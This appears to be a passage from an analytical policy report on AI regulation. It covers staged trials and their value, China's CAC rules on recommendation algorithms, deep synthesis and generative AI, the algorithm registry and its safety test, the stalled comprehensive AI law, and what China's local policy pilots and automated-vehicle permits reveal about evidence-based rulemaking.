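**Harm shows up during the trial.** Suppose the trial detects a dangerous technology only half the time. A clean result lowers the probability of danger from 5% to about 2.6%. The expected loss from going from a tenth to full scale would still be about 23, against a gain of 10, so the government shouldn't proceed even though nothing went wrong. Rare harms are especially hard to find. If a system seriously harms one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 users has about a 10% chance of producing even one case, and raising that to 95% would take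 about 30,000 users.

Guerreiro and colleagues put the trade-off in a formula. If κ is the smallest number of participants that guarantees useful information, a trial with a smaller number, *m*, produces it with probability (*m*/κ)^α, where α is below one. If κ is a tenth of the population and α is one half, halving the trial in the worked example lowers the chance of getting useful information to 71%. The value of the trial falls from 5.5 to about 4.7, even though fewer people are at risk.

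The length of a trial is a harder problem than its size. Guerreiro and colleagues allow long-run harm to differ from short-run harm by a random amount, and a one-year trial might well miss a gradual loss of skill among students. The technology also changes during the trial. If time horizons double every four months, the system that firms want to release after a year will have a time horizon eight times as long as that of the system officials studied. The trial may still be a good guide to how people behave around chatbots, but it is a much poorer guide to what the next model can do.

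When laboratory tests work, they are better than a trial because they expose nobody to the danger. In the worked example, a year of testing that always caught the danger would be worth 9.5, and tests that caught it 92% of the time would match the trial's 5.5. But Gans points out that laboratory tests can measure direct effects, not how people will adapt. Tests are therefore better suited to detecting dangerous capabilities, and trials to detecting social harms.

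**Officials can stop the harm.** Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of language models in secondary schools, which may be impossible to withdraw even if they clearly harm learning. A developer who has published a model's weights cannot recall the copies. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* draws on earlier management research to warn that a series of decisions counts as an option only if the holder has a credible right to act later, a limited downside and a real decision still to make. A trial that politics would always prevent officials from ending does not meet these conditions.

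In the worked example, officials have little room for error. Suppose a dangerous technology goes into full use whenever they fail to detect the danger or fail to stop it. The trial is then better than no use only if they both detect the danger and stop it at least 88% of the time. If they have a 90% chance of doing each, they have an 81% chance of doing both, and the trial loses 3 on average.

### Observing outcomes and enforcing the limit

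These calculations assume that the trial stays at a tenth of full scale. If a firm secretly ran it at three tenths, the trial's value would fall from 5.5 to −2.5. Regulators can fairly easily check a limit on the number of customers when a company serves them from its own computers. Limits on development are harder to check. According to Gan, a regulator enforcing a pause would need to confirm that no computing power was being used to train or improve models, while one enforcing a ceiling on risk would need outside experts to estimate the risk. Computing power is measurable, but Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that safety research is hard to tell from research that makes models more capable.

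Hidden progress also weakens restraint between companies. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can race or keep to a safe pace. Each sees the other's progress only after a delay *L*, when the other deploys a model. If the maximum speed is 1 and the safe pace is *g*, a firm that cheats builds a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival notices. With a six-month delay and a safe pace of half the maximum, the lead equals three months of progress at maximum speed. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms can sustain mutual restraint only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside companies could shorten this delay.

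This model is about rivals watching each other, but a regulator who learns of a system only on release has the same problem. A limit also needs to cover all the leading developers. In the calibrated model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), when one laboratory slows down, its rivals only partly match it, so the industry gets only part of the safety benefit that a common rule would bring.

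These problems make an ideal speed limit unrealistic for now, but a rough one may still be worth having. A regulator could allow for some cheating by setting the limit well below the level it thinks is safe, though this would make the trial smaller and the learning slower.

### The cost of holding back

The worked example understates the benefits lost through caution because it covers only two years. Over ten years, with the same single loss, full use from the start would be worth 100 − 50 = 50, and a ban would forgo all of it. The trial would be worth 81.5 if harm were proportional to use, but 36.5 if any use triggered the whole loss. In the latter case, the government would do better to allow full use immediately.

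Gan's model of risk ceilings shows how much the time horizon matters. In one scenario, a laboratory concentrates on safety research before resuming development at the usual speed, which reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Customers lose the whole value of the laboratory's services over the first two years, but only 13% of it over five years. These figures are based on assumed, not measured, risks. A laboratory with impatient investors or a close foreign rival might also care mostly about the first two years.

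Some critics of early regulation want more than a smaller delay. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* describes Adam Thierer's case for "permissionless innovation", under which government would enforce existing laws and otherwise rely on voluntary standards. Even the prospect of new rules can do harm. Gans cites Galasso and Luo's finding that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after an extension of product liability became possible. Fewer patents don't necessarily mean fewer useful products, but the drop is a reason not to announce restrictions casually.

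A rule can be hard to reverse. Sims, an economist who studies environmental policy, explains that irreversible damage is a reason to act early, while sunk costs and political inflexibility are often stronger reasons to wait. The opinion article *The negative feedback loop that could "doom" AI* cites America's 1970 environmental review law as a statute that stayed in force for decades with little improvement, although its drawbacks were obvious almost from the beginning. Broad AI laws carry the same risk if legislators define categories too soon, as they nearly did with general-purpose models in the AI Act.

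Which irreversibility matters more depends on the risk. The textbook *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) similarly concludes that in climate policy, waiting can be optimal when people learn fast and damage builds slowly, while early action is better when learning is slow and a tipping point may be close. Many consumer harms from AI fit the first case, so a provisional rule or a trial makes sense. A model that could help someone cause mass casualties is closer to the second. For that risk, the government needs testing before release and a capability trigger already in law, because a trial would come too late.

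The danger of fixing the wrong categories is mainly a reason to delay settling a law's details, and a much weaker reason to delay giving a regulator broad powers. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit, for example, needs a regulator with the power to apply the cap to every relevant firm and to change its level without going back to the legislature.

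## How China's national AI rules build on one another

Between the end of 2021 and July 2023, the CAC, China's main internet regulator, issued three binding rules on AI, covering recommendation algorithms, "deep synthesis" (the Chinese regulatory term for AI-generated media) and generative AI services. Each later rule reused parts of the one before. The most important was the algorithm registry, which began as a filing system and became something close to a licensing system.

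### Recommendation algorithms

In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) follows the first rule back to a dispute over Toutiao, a news app owned by ByteDance, which later created TikTok. Toutiao used an algorithm to choose stories for each reader, and by 2016 it was the most popular news app in China. That December, ByteDance's founder told a business magazine that the app did not need an editor-in-chief. The Communist Party disagreed. It could hold a person responsible when a newspaper or website featured the wrong story, but at Toutiao nobody had picked the story. The *People's Daily* attacked the app in three articles in September 2017, and the following April the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of it for three weeks.

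Regulators later expanded the rule to address other people's concerns. In September 2020, a magazine article about delivery algorithms that pushed food couriers to run red lights caused a public outcry. Advisers who worked on the rule told Sheehan that the outcry led to its protections for workers. China's competition regulator co-signed the final version, which added a ban on using algorithms for unfair competition.

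The rule took effect in March 2022. It requires platforms to adjust their lists of trending topics by hand to reflect "mainstream value orientations". Platforms may not charge different kinds of customers unreasonably different prices, and they must protect the pay and rest of workers whose schedules an algorithm sets. Users can switch recommendations off, delete the tags a platform uses to profile them, and ask for an explanation when an algorithm seriously affects their rights.

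Much of this was already in older rules, but the registry was a new tool. A CAC regulation of December 2019 had required platforms to adjust their recommendation systems and trending lists in favour of approved content, and a 2018 regulation had introduced security assessments for online services that could sway public opinion.

### Deep synthesis

In February 2019 an internet user known as "Face Change Bro" posted a clip from a 1994 television drama with one actress's face replaced by another's. Two months later a legislative subcommittee announced a civil code amendment against faking a person's likeness. That August a face-swapping app called Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days of its release, and by November the CAC had issued a regulation that banned fake news made with deep learning and required labels on synthetic media. The regulation came quickly,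 but it did not make clear which applications it covered or what a proper label looked like.

The deep synthesis rule, in force from January 2023, was a more careful attempt. It reused the registry and extended it to companies that supply the technology to someone else's service. Providers must review prompts and outputs, register users under their real names, and remind anyone editing another person's face or voice to ask for consent. They must also put a digital watermark in everything they generate, and content that might mislead the public needs a visible label as well. Later rules adopted this labelling system, including a 2025 regulation devoted entirely to labels.

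The term "deep synthesis" came from industry. In May 2020 the research institute of Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, published a report arguing that the word "deepfake" stigmatised a useful technology. Regulators adopted the milder name and the report's much wider definition, which included generated text. Sheehan suggests the lobbying may have partly backfired. The wider definition also covered ChatGPT, which OpenAI released five days after the CAC signed the rule.

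### Generative AI services

Officials decided almost at once that the deep synthesis rule's coverage was inadequate. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, gives two reasons. Labels make sense for a fake video but do much less about false or forbidden statements in a chatbot's answers. The rule also applied only to services provided over the internet, so it missed offline software. The CAC's April 2023 draft covered nearly the same applications and kept the registry, the security assessment and the label, but added duties on training data and on the accuracy of what a model generates.

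Reusing these tools probably saved time. Almost four and a half years passed between the *People's Daily* articles and the day the recommendation rule took effect. For deep synthesis, almost four years passed between the face-swap video and the dedicated rule. For generative AI, the gap was eight and a half months. But the pandemic also delayed the first two rules, the stopgap regulations of 2019 made them less urgent, and ChatGPT attracted far more political attention than a face-swapping app. Still, drafters have much less to invent if they can tell companies to file in an existing registry. The CAC had been preparing since 2017 without knowing it, so a country that starts with no registry and no earlier rules shouldn't expect to match China's speed.

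### From filing to licensing

A company must file in the registry if its algorithm has "public opinion properties" or could mobilise society. Officials read this broadly. The first batch of filings, published in August 2022, ranged from search-engine filters to apps that recommend parenting tips. The recommendation rule gave companies ten working days after starting a service to file, so at this stage officials might first hear of an algorithm when people were already using it. Companies file each algorithm separately, so some had to make more than five filings for a single app.

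The company states the algorithm's name and type, the form of the service and where the company uses it, and attaches a security self-assessment. The CAC's user manual for the registry shows that officials ask for considerably more than the rule mentions, including whether input data contains biometric or personal information and which open-source and self-built datasets the company used in training. The CAC then publishes a short, non-technical description and keeps the rest private to protect trade secrets.

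The registry at first resembled many others in China, where the state keeps records of everything from construction projects to car colours. These registries normally aren't licensing systems. In 2023, however, officials began withholding acceptance of generative AI filings until they were satisfied that a model was safe enough to release. The new measures had not changed the registration procedure, so companies had to talk to the regulator to find out what it would accept. Angela Zhang's *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* treats the combination of registration and security assessment before launch as a licensing requirement, the only one of its kind in the world at the time.

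In October 2023, the standards committee TC260 published a draft that set numerical limits for these informal demands. It required that less than 4% of each training dataset be objectionable, and that more than 90% of a model's outputs on sensitive topics, including politics, race and gender, be acceptable. The draft also limited the share of sensitive questions a model could refuse, since otherwise a developer could pass by making the model refuse nearly everything.

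Sheehan (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* that the test now consists of thousands of questions on subjects ranging from age discrimination to inciting people to subvert state power, and that at least 90% of a model's answers must be "correct". The requirement initially slowed releases. Some companies waited several months for a decision, while others gave up on generative AI because of the demands and turned to industrial applications. Sheehan thinks enforcement has since become much more streamlined.

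The CAC reports that 302 generative AI services had completed registration by the end of 2024, 238 of them during that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. That is a respectable rate for a new procedure, but the figures cover only successful registrations. They leave out failed applications, waiting times and services that never applied.

A pass mark of 90% is also fairly lenient for a system with many users. If a model that only just passed were asked 100,000 sensitive questions a day, similar to those in the test, about 10,000 of its answers would be unacceptable. The duty to screen prompts and outputs after release therefore still matters, even for models that pass.

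### How the generative AI measures changed

The final measures of July 2023 were much less demanding than the April draft. Angela Zhang traces most of the differences article by article.

| Subject | April draft | July final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | No express exemption for research or internal use | Exempts research, development and use if the service is not available to the public in China (Article 2) |
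| Registration and security assessment | All public services | Only services able to influence public opinion or mobilise society (Article 17) |
| Training data | Providers must ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take measures to improve these qualities (Article 7) |
| Generated content | Must be true and accurate | Providers must take measures to improve accuracy and reliability (Article 4) |
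| Prohibited output | Providers must retrain the model within three months to stop it recurring | No three-month deadline |
| User data | No profiling of users | No ban on profiling, but no unlawful retention or sharing of data (Article 11) |
| Misuse by customers | Suspend or end service, even for breaches of commercial or social ethics | May warn the user or limit functions instead, and only for illegal activity (Article 14) |

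The changes to the accuracy duties mattered most. Nobody knew how to build a language model that generates only true statements, so every provider would have violated the April version. The final text moved from strict liability towards a negligence standard, which a careful company can meet. It kept two politically important duties. Services must uphold "core socialist values", and providers must not infringe intellectual property rights during training.

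The CAC wrote the draft alone, but six other bodies signed the final text, including the national planning agency and the ministries responsible for industry and for science and technology. Angela Zhang reads the result as a compromise after intense negotiations, in which officials who wanted to develop AI prevailed over those who wanted tight control. Chinese companies and scholars had also attacked the draft in public. Officials were receptive because the economy was weak, an earlier crackdown on technology companies had frightened investors, and American export controls were cutting off advanced chips. The law professor Zhang Linghan welcomed the final measures in an article and called failure to develop "the greatest insecurity" in its title. Because the negotiations were private, Angela Zhang's account of who won is a plausible inference from the text and the list of signatories.

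Officials consulted well in this episode, but they revised the rule before they could observe its effects. The "interim" measures also aren't an experiment in Gubler's strict sense, because they have no expiry date and no plan for collecting data to decide what should replace them. They were still in force more than three years later. China's approach is clearly incremental, but there is much less evidence that it is experimental.

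### Numbers that officials can change without a new rule

TC260 set the 90% threshold in a separate document, which it drafted two months after the generative AI measures took effect and finalised in February 2024. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. Officials could raise the pass mark or add questions about a new risk by revising the standard, without changing the measures. They had taken the same approach to deep synthesis. The rule required a "conspicuous label in a reasonable position", and a 2023 technical standard clarified what that involved.

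Companies and researchers help write these standards, which brings in people who know what a model can do. The process has also become very large. China has formulated nearly 200 key AI standards, according to industry ministry figures reported in Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026), though these cover AI throughout the economy and most may have little to do with safety.

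This approach makes the law less clear. China's national standard for generative AI is formally only recommended, but officials are unlikely to accept a filing from a company that ignores it. A threshold can therefore bind companies without going through the procedure for a binding rule. China also applied duties before its standards were ready and negotiated case by case until the numbers were set, whereas the EU postponed duties because its standards were late. This order affects the response time, which is about fifteen months instead of eight and a half when counted from ChatGPT's release to the final version of the test. That is still much faster than the EU.

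### The argument for "small, fast, flexible" rules

Chinese officials call their approach *xiao, kuai, ling*, or "small, fast, flexible". Sheehan argues that it let China regulate heavily without crippling its AI companies. Each rule addressed a specific issue and refined tools from earlier rules, and regulators got years of practice working directly with developers. Chinese models were well behind American ones when the generative AI measures took effect in 2023, but some were competitive by early 2025.

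Sheehan doesn't claim that regulation caused this. Capital, researchers and computing power matter far more, and he thinks American companies have since regained some of their lead. China's record is good evidence against the claim that testing before release must ruin an AI industry. It is weaker evidence for narrow rules, because nobody knows how the same companies would have done under a comprehensive law with similar tests.

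Zhang Linghan (2026) argues from the regulator's side in *Progressive AI regulation* that Chinese rules respond to observable problems instead of hypothetical ones, and regulate how companies use a technology more than the technology itself. The generative AI measures, for example, focus on services and leave developers room to improve the underlying models. Zhang also sees the word "interim" in the measures' title as a sign that the government expects to revise the framework as it learns. More recent rules, such as those on AI companions, follow the same pattern.

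Waiting for an observable problem made sense for face-swapped videos because regulators could learn from the early cases. But if a model could help someone cause mass casualties, rules written after the problem appeared would come too late, as would a trial. Angela Zhang has a similar worry about the lenient final measures, warning that regulatory lags could lead to AI accidents or even disasters. The measures also exempt systems that are not available to the public, so they would not cover a powerful model that a laboratory used only for its own research.

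### Objections from companies and the public

O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan's complaint about vague rules applies most to the political duties. No engineer can test whether a recommendation system will "actively transmit positive energy", just as none could test for "safe enough" in 2023, before the draft standard existed. Angela Zhang argues that, because agencies and courts have so much discretion, businesses pay close attention to the political signal a rule sends. In July 2023 that signal was encouraging. But the crackdown of 2020 to 2022 had shown how fast it could change, and an interim measure gives little assurance that it won't change again. Standards have reduced the uncertainty where they set numbers, which leaves the political duties as the least predictable part of the system.

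Companies also complain about the accumulation of rules. Each rule may be narrow, but one chatbot app can fall under all three, as well as the laws on data, privacy and cybersecurity. Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) reports that a draft AI law by scholars at Zhejiang University is meant to address complaints about duplicate compliance work, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on small firms. Reusing the registry let companies file in one system but did little to reduce the number of filings.

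Angela Zhang finds that the generative AI measures offer ordinary people "little protective value" because they largely repeat existing law without defining anyone's rights. For instance, they forbid providers to infringe intellectual property but don't specify when training on a copyrighted book is an infringement. The lawyer Zeng Lin, quoted in Zhong (2026), *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？*, says the measures are also only a departmental rule, low in the legal hierarchy. A court can therefore use them to judge how careful a provider should have been, but cannot decide a copyright claim directly under them.

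This criticism applies less well to the recommendation rule, which gives users some specific rights. The two main delivery companies also gave couriers more time for deliveries, and Meituan reported in its registry filing that it calculates four time estimates for each delivery and uses the longest. But Sheehan notes anecdotal evidence that couriers' work remained gruelling. The registry recorded a change to an algorithm, and nobody appears to have used the registry to check whether fewer couriers were getting hurt. Sheehan also points out that the rules protect people from companies but not from the state.

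The system's focus on information control is a more basic problem for anyone who wants to copy it. All three rules grew out of the party's concern about online content, and the 90% test measures what a model will output on sensitive subjects. A model could get a perfect score and still be very good at breaking into a hospital's network. The condition for filing has the same bias, since a biology model used by a few hundred scientists might be dangerous but would be unlikely to mobilise society.

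A registry or testing procedure can serve other purposes, however, and China has broadened the scope of its own. Sheehan reports that in the past two years China's regulations have also begun to address psychological harm to users and job losses. To cover dangerous capabilities, regulators would have to change both the test questions and the condition that decides who takes the test. The questions are much easier to change because they are in a standard.

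### The unfinished comprehensive law

China has gone from narrow rules to a general law once before. For years its ministries governed the internet through separate regulations, which the Cybersecurity Law of 2017 then drew together. In June 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, announced that it would begin preparing a draft AI law that year, and Sheehan thought a draft might appear in late 2023 or 2024. The government had not published one by late 2026.

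The official position in 2026 has been encouraging but vague. According to a translation in China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan*, the State Council promised in the preface to its plan, released in May, to accelerate "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence". The plan lists fourteen draft laws for submission to the legislature and more than two dozen in preparation, but none of them is an AI law. Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026) reports that the legislature, in its own plan, asks the responsible bodies to proceed with research and drafting but leaves open whether it will review a bill. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that on 3 November an official of the national planning agency again promised faster work on a "foundational, comprehensive" law.

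At least four groups of scholars have written draft AI laws of their own. Concordia AI compares three of them in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The drafts from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the China University of Political Science and Law are each about 30 pages long, while one that Nanjing University scholars released in April 2026 is only 13. The Nanjing draft would prohibit some uses, define high-risk activities, and assign duties to developers, providers and users, but it would leave most of the detail to departmental regulations. Zhejiang University's draft followed in October.

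Opponents think even attempting a unified law is premature. Concordia AI cites two April 2026 articles in state media arguing that "conditions are not ripe" for one and that a systematic law would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology. Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, takes a milder position in the Legal Daily interview. Zhi would keep using narrow rules until lawmakers understand how AI develops, how industries use it and how well the present rules work. Zhi thinks a general law written too soon would try to cover everything and end up as empty principles.

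None of these conditions includes a test for whether lawmakers have met it. AI will probably keep changing for years, so a government that waits until it understands how the technology is developing could wait indefinitely. The rigidity objection also applies much more to a detailed statute than to the Nanjing draft, which could leave thresholds and testing methods to departmental rules and standards.

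Delaying legislation also has drawbacks. The registry, China's most important tool for regulating AI, still rests on departmental rules. Zhi wants to move it and security assessments into higher-level law so that officials have more authority to enforce them. Courts must also decide AI disputes before the legislature acts, because judges may not refuse a case on the grounds that no statute covers it, as Cheng (2026) explains in *小螺号｜最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性*. In September 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidance on these disputes. The guidance ties a company's liability to how much control it has over a risk, the sort of general principle that a short AI law might contain.

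## What China's local policy pilots teach, and how they mislead

Each of the CAC's national AI rules took effect across China on a single day, so officials had no unregulated city to compare with. But China has an older way of making policy that allows such comparisons. Since the 1980s, ministries have tried most major reforms in a limited number of places before deciding whether to adopt them nationally.

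In 2008 the political scientist Sebastian Heilmann called this system "experimentation under hierarchy". Local governments invent and adapt policies, and the centre decides which ones may spread. A trial may begin with a city acting alone. If central officials like it, a ministry usually turns it into a formal pilot within a year or two by publishing general guidelines and then assigning sites or asking for volunteers. Each site writes its own plan, so several versions of a policy can run at once. The ministry presents the most successful sites as models, adds more places in later waves, and may eventually issue a national policy. Officials call this going "from point to surface". When a pilot disappoints, the ministry usually just stops adding sites, which spares everyone embarrassment but means officials elsewhere may never find out what went wrong.

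The Communist Party first used local pilots in the 1940s, when it was too weak to carry out land reform everywhere at once. Those early pilots mostly copied a model the central leadership had already chosen. Later pilots, under Deng Xiaoping, were more open-ended, and many scholars give them much of the credit for China's economic rise.

### Who gets to run a pilot

Wang and Yang (2025), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, examine how much the government learns from its pilots. An earlier version of the paper (2021) gives the effect sizes. Wang and Yang collected 19,812 central and local government documents from 1980 to 2020 and identified 633 experiments run by 98 central ministries and commissions. The average experiment lasted 2.25 years. About 54% of the completed experiments became national policies, so the central government drops many ideas it once thought promising. The database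 leaves out local trials that never won central approval.

China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, wants pilot sites to be "fairly representative" of the country. To check whether they were, Wang and Yang calculated a *t*-statistic for each experiment:

t = (Y₁ − Y₀) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀)

*Y*₁ is average GDP per person in the places that took part, measured the year before they joined, and *Y*₀ is the average in places that did not. The denominator is the standard error of the difference between the two averages, which depends on the spread (*s*) and number (*n*) of places in each group. A positive *t* means the places that took part were richer on average. The test compares cities and counties only with others in the same province.

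The sites were richer than other places in 80.7% of experiments. In about half of all experiments, a statistical test rejected representative selection at the 10% level. The skew varied widely between types of national experiment.

| Type of experiment | Average *t* | Share with representative sites |
|---|---|---|
| Centre assigned the sites | 2.53 | 61% |
| Local governments could volunteer | 3.01 | 36% |
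| Sites were provinces | 1.11 | 72% |
| Sites were cities | 4.30 | 29% |
| Sites were counties | 1.55 | 57% |
| Industry and information technology | 4.00 | 40% |
| Transport | 0.93 | 84% |

Two innocent explanations for choosing rich places don't seem to fit the evidence. Complicated policies may need capable local governments, but simple experiments were about as skewed as complex ones. Ministries may also have been showing off policies they had already decided to adopt, but the skew was worse when they had not set a timetable for national adoption, which is when they had most to learn.

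Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of the skew to political motives. Local leaders who took part in a successful experiment were 22.3% more likely to be promoted, while those who took part in a failed one saw no such benefit. Cities joined more experiments when their leaders were young and junior enough to have good promotion prospects. When a province's former official became head of a ministry, that ministry assigned the province 28.8% more experiments. Cities with recent protests were less likely to be chosen, presumably because the central government puts stability first.

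### Extra effort and what the centre makes of it

Once their area was chosen for a pilot, local leaders worked hard to make it succeed. Each additional experiment raised a county's spending in the relevant budget category by about 5%, and by more if the leader had good promotion prospects. Wang and Yang compared budget categories within the same county and year, so a county that was spending more on everything would not distort the result. When policies later went national, the places that had not taken part in the pilots did not raise their spending, so the policies ran there without the extra money that had supported the pilots.

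This would do little harm if the central government discounted results from rich, highly motivated sites, but Wang and Yang found evidence that it doesn't. Chinese counties earn money by converting farmland for development, and how much they earn depends partly on local terrain and national interest rates, which have nothing to do with a pilot's merits. If these factors doubled a participating county's land revenue, the policy on trial became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national. Its chances also rose by 7.1 points if a new leader's career incentives were one standard deviation stronger than the previous leader's.

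After national adoption, the average effect on economic growth was 74% smaller in the new places than it had been in the pilot sites. If the same drop applied to an AI rule that cut some harm by 20% in its pilot cities, officials should expect a cut of only about 5% nationally, which might not justify the rule's cost. But the 74% figure is for economic growth and may not carry over to safety. Some of the drop would also occur with honest pilots, because policies whose trials went well by luck are more likely to be adopted nationally.

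One of the longer experiments shows how a skewed sample can hide the harm a policy does. From 2003 the government let selected counties deal directly with their province instead of going through the city above them. The policy raised growth in the first counties, which were unusually rich, but poorer counties did worse after they joined. Wang and Yang estimate that adopting the policy everywhere would have had no net effect, because gains in some counties would have cancelled losses in others. The government ended the experiment in 2015 without adopting the policy nationally. By then the experiment had covered more than 1,200 counties, including many poor ones, and this broader coverage may have prevented a mistaken national rollout.

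Wang and Yang's results are a reason to distrust what a typical pilot seems to show, but they don't mean that China would have done better without pilots. The study did not compare pilots with adopting every policy nationally from the start, which could well have led to worse mistakes.

Two other problems matter more for AI than for most policies. The first is how long pilots take. At METR's doubling time of 129 days, AI time horizons would double about six times during an average pilot. The second is that local governments have become less inventive. In *Laboratories of Autocracy*, Luo, Wang and Yang (2026) traced policy ideas through 3.7 million documents from 2004 to 2020 and found that about 80% of them originated locally. Before 2013, an official who was one standard deviation more innovative had about 8% better promotion prospects. That advantage then disappeared, and officials who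 complied quickly and thoroughly with central orders gained a similar one. Local governments also became twice as likely to copy central directives word for word. If every site runs the same version of a policy, the central government cannot compare different ones.

A local policy also doesn't necessarily spread just because it works. Luo and colleagues found that adoption of a local policy falls by about 40% once the politician who created it leaves office, and that cities whose leaders are career rivals are less likely to learn from each other.

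### The national AI pilot zones

China's Ministry of Science and Technology began setting up AI pilot zones in 2019. Its *Guidelines for National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zone* (2019) set a target of about 20 zones by 2023. Beijing's was the first, and an official put the total at 17 in December 2021, according to Xinhua's *17 AI pilot zones built in China* (2021).

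The zones were to demonstrate AI in fields such as medicine and transport, try out policies on subjects including data sharing, intellectual property and security, and run long-term "social experiments". The experiments were to produce objective records of how AI affected people's behaviour, jobs and incomes.

As tests of policy, however, the zones had most of the weaknesses that Wang and Yang describe. Cities volunteered, and in principle they needed a core AI industry worth more than 5 billion yuan (about $700 million), strong research institutes and dedicated funding. CSET's *China Creates National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zones* (2020) describes the zones as meant to expand the industry where it had "already taken firm root". The ministry wanted some regional balance, and the first eleven zones included inland cities such as Xi'an and one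 county, Deqing. But a rule that works in Shenzhen, with its many AI companies and specialists, might fail in a city whose officials have no experience with AI developers.

The zones also tried many policies at once, so it is hard to tell which ones had an effect. Local governments reported on their own progress every December, and China's Ministry of Science and Technology promised to evaluate the zones only "in due course". The guidelines did not require comparison cities or outcomes chosen in advance. When the ministry revised the guidelines in 2020, it kept the social experiments but put more emphasis on solving technical problems and bringing AI to market.

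The ministry does not appear to have published an evaluation of any rule that the zones tested, but academics have studied the zones' broader effects. *Artificial intelligence policy and urban resilience* (2026) compared changes in pilot cities with changes elsewhere, using data on 283 cities from 2010 to 2023, and estimated that becoming a zone raised a composite index of urban resilience by 0.038. Other economists have used the zones to study income inequality and green innovation. This research relies on the questionable assumption that cities with strong AI industries would otherwise have followed the same path as the rest. Even if the estimates are right, they show that extra support and status helped the chosen cities, and the CAC can't use them to judge whether any particular AI rule made people safer.

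No national AI rule clearly came out of the pilot zones. Sheehan traces the CAC's three rules to Toutiao, face-swapping and ChatGPT, which were all national concerns from the start.

### Shenzhen's and Shanghai's AI regulations

Two of the pilot cities passed their own AI regulations in 2022, and Shenzhen's took effect on 1 November. It lets companies test low-risk AI products that no national or local standard covers if the products meet advanced international standards, as Shenzhen Daily's *Legislation allows city to pilot AI products and services* (2022) reports. Like the exemptions that Philipsen and colleagues describe, this provision tests products rather than the rule itself. Officials might learn whether a delivery robot blocks the pavement, but not whether Shenzhen's lighter treatment of such robots is better than another city's.

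Shanghai's regulation took effect a month earlier. The Shanghai Municipal People's Congress' *Regulations for the Promotion of the Development of the Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2022) is mostly about providing the local industry with computing power, finance and talent. It also calls for compliance reviews of products on a high-risk list, while makers of less risky products disclose information beforehand and face controls afterwards.

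Wang, Zhu and colleagues argue in *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China* that such local regulations typically repeat existing provisions and promote the regional industry without creating new legal norms. This is a little harsh on Shenzhen's exemption and Shanghai's list, but it fairly describes the regulations' main purpose. Neither city appears to have published an evaluation of how its regulation affected safety, or even a count of the products that used the exemption.

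The CAC had little time to learn from either city anyway. ChatGPT appeared four weeks after Shenzhen's regulation took effect, and the CAC published its draft measures on generative AI less than five months after that. Some scholars' drafts of a national AI law single out high-risk uses, as Shanghai's regulation does, but that idea could just as easily have come from the EU's AI Act.

### Permits for automated vehicles

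China's trials of automated vehicles have come closer to Heilmann's model. Each permit allows a particular company to run particular vehicles on particular roads, so officials can see where the risk is and withdraw the permit if something goes wrong. The city of Beijing issued rules for road tests in December 2017. Only four months later, three ministries issued national trial rules that left individual permits to local authorities.

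Cities and ministries then loosened the limits in stages. Revised national rules in 2021 covered demonstration services with passengers. In 2022 Shenzhen allowed cars with no driver in designated areas and made the owner or manager pay when such a car was at fault in an accident. Four ministries began a national pilot in 2023 for cars that can drive themselves under some conditions. In December 2025 the industry ministry approved the first two models, each for use on specified roads in one city.

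Wang and colleagues see this as a progression from local experiments to national standards. Of the three kinds of AI pilot, it is the only one that clearly led to national rules, but it has been slow where the stakes are highest. Officials proposed adding automated driving to the national road traffic law in 2021, and the amendment was still a proposal when Wang and colleagues wrote in late 2024.

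The trials also produced better data than the AI zones did. Under the 2018 rules, companies had to submit progress reports every six months and explain crashes. Beijing's public reports gave the number of companies, vehicles and kilometres driven. But kilometres driven don't measure safety, and no Chinese authority appears to have published a comparison of injury rates on roads with automated vehicles and similar roads without them. The early national rules were probably based more on officials' experience of running a permit system than on evidence about which permit conditions prevented crashes.

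### Designing a more informative pilot

A better pilot could study the couriers whom the CAC's recommendation rule was meant to protect. Suppose officials want to know whether requiring delivery platforms to extend their time limits by 10% would reduce injuries. They could choose 60 cities that reflect the country's mix of sizes and incomes, and pair those with similar injury rates. They would then toss a coin to decide which city in each pair gets the rule first. The other city would get it a year later if it worked.

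Random assignment takes the choice of sites away from ambitious mayors and ministers with favourites. The comparison cities show what would have happened without the rule, for example if injuries fell everywhere because of a mild winter. Matching and randomising by city have a cost, though, because couriers in the same city share the same weather, traffic and police. The evidence from *N* couriers is worth only as much as that from

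N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent couriers, where *m* is the number studied in each city and *ρ* is how strongly outcomes within a city are correlated. If *ρ* is 0.02, studying 1,000 couriers in each of 10 cities is worth about 480 independent couriers. Studying 100 in each of 100 cities is worth about 3,360, although the total is 10,000 both times. A few showcase cities are therefore a poor basis for a national rule, however much data each of them collects.

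Before the pilot starts, officials should publish the main outcome (say, injuries per million deliveries) and the result that would make them drop the rule. Otherwise, a ministry whose rule failed to reduce injuries could announce instead that the rule had improved couriers' satisfaction. Officials should also plan to report results separately for rich and poor cities, because an average can hide losses, as it would have in the county finance experiment.

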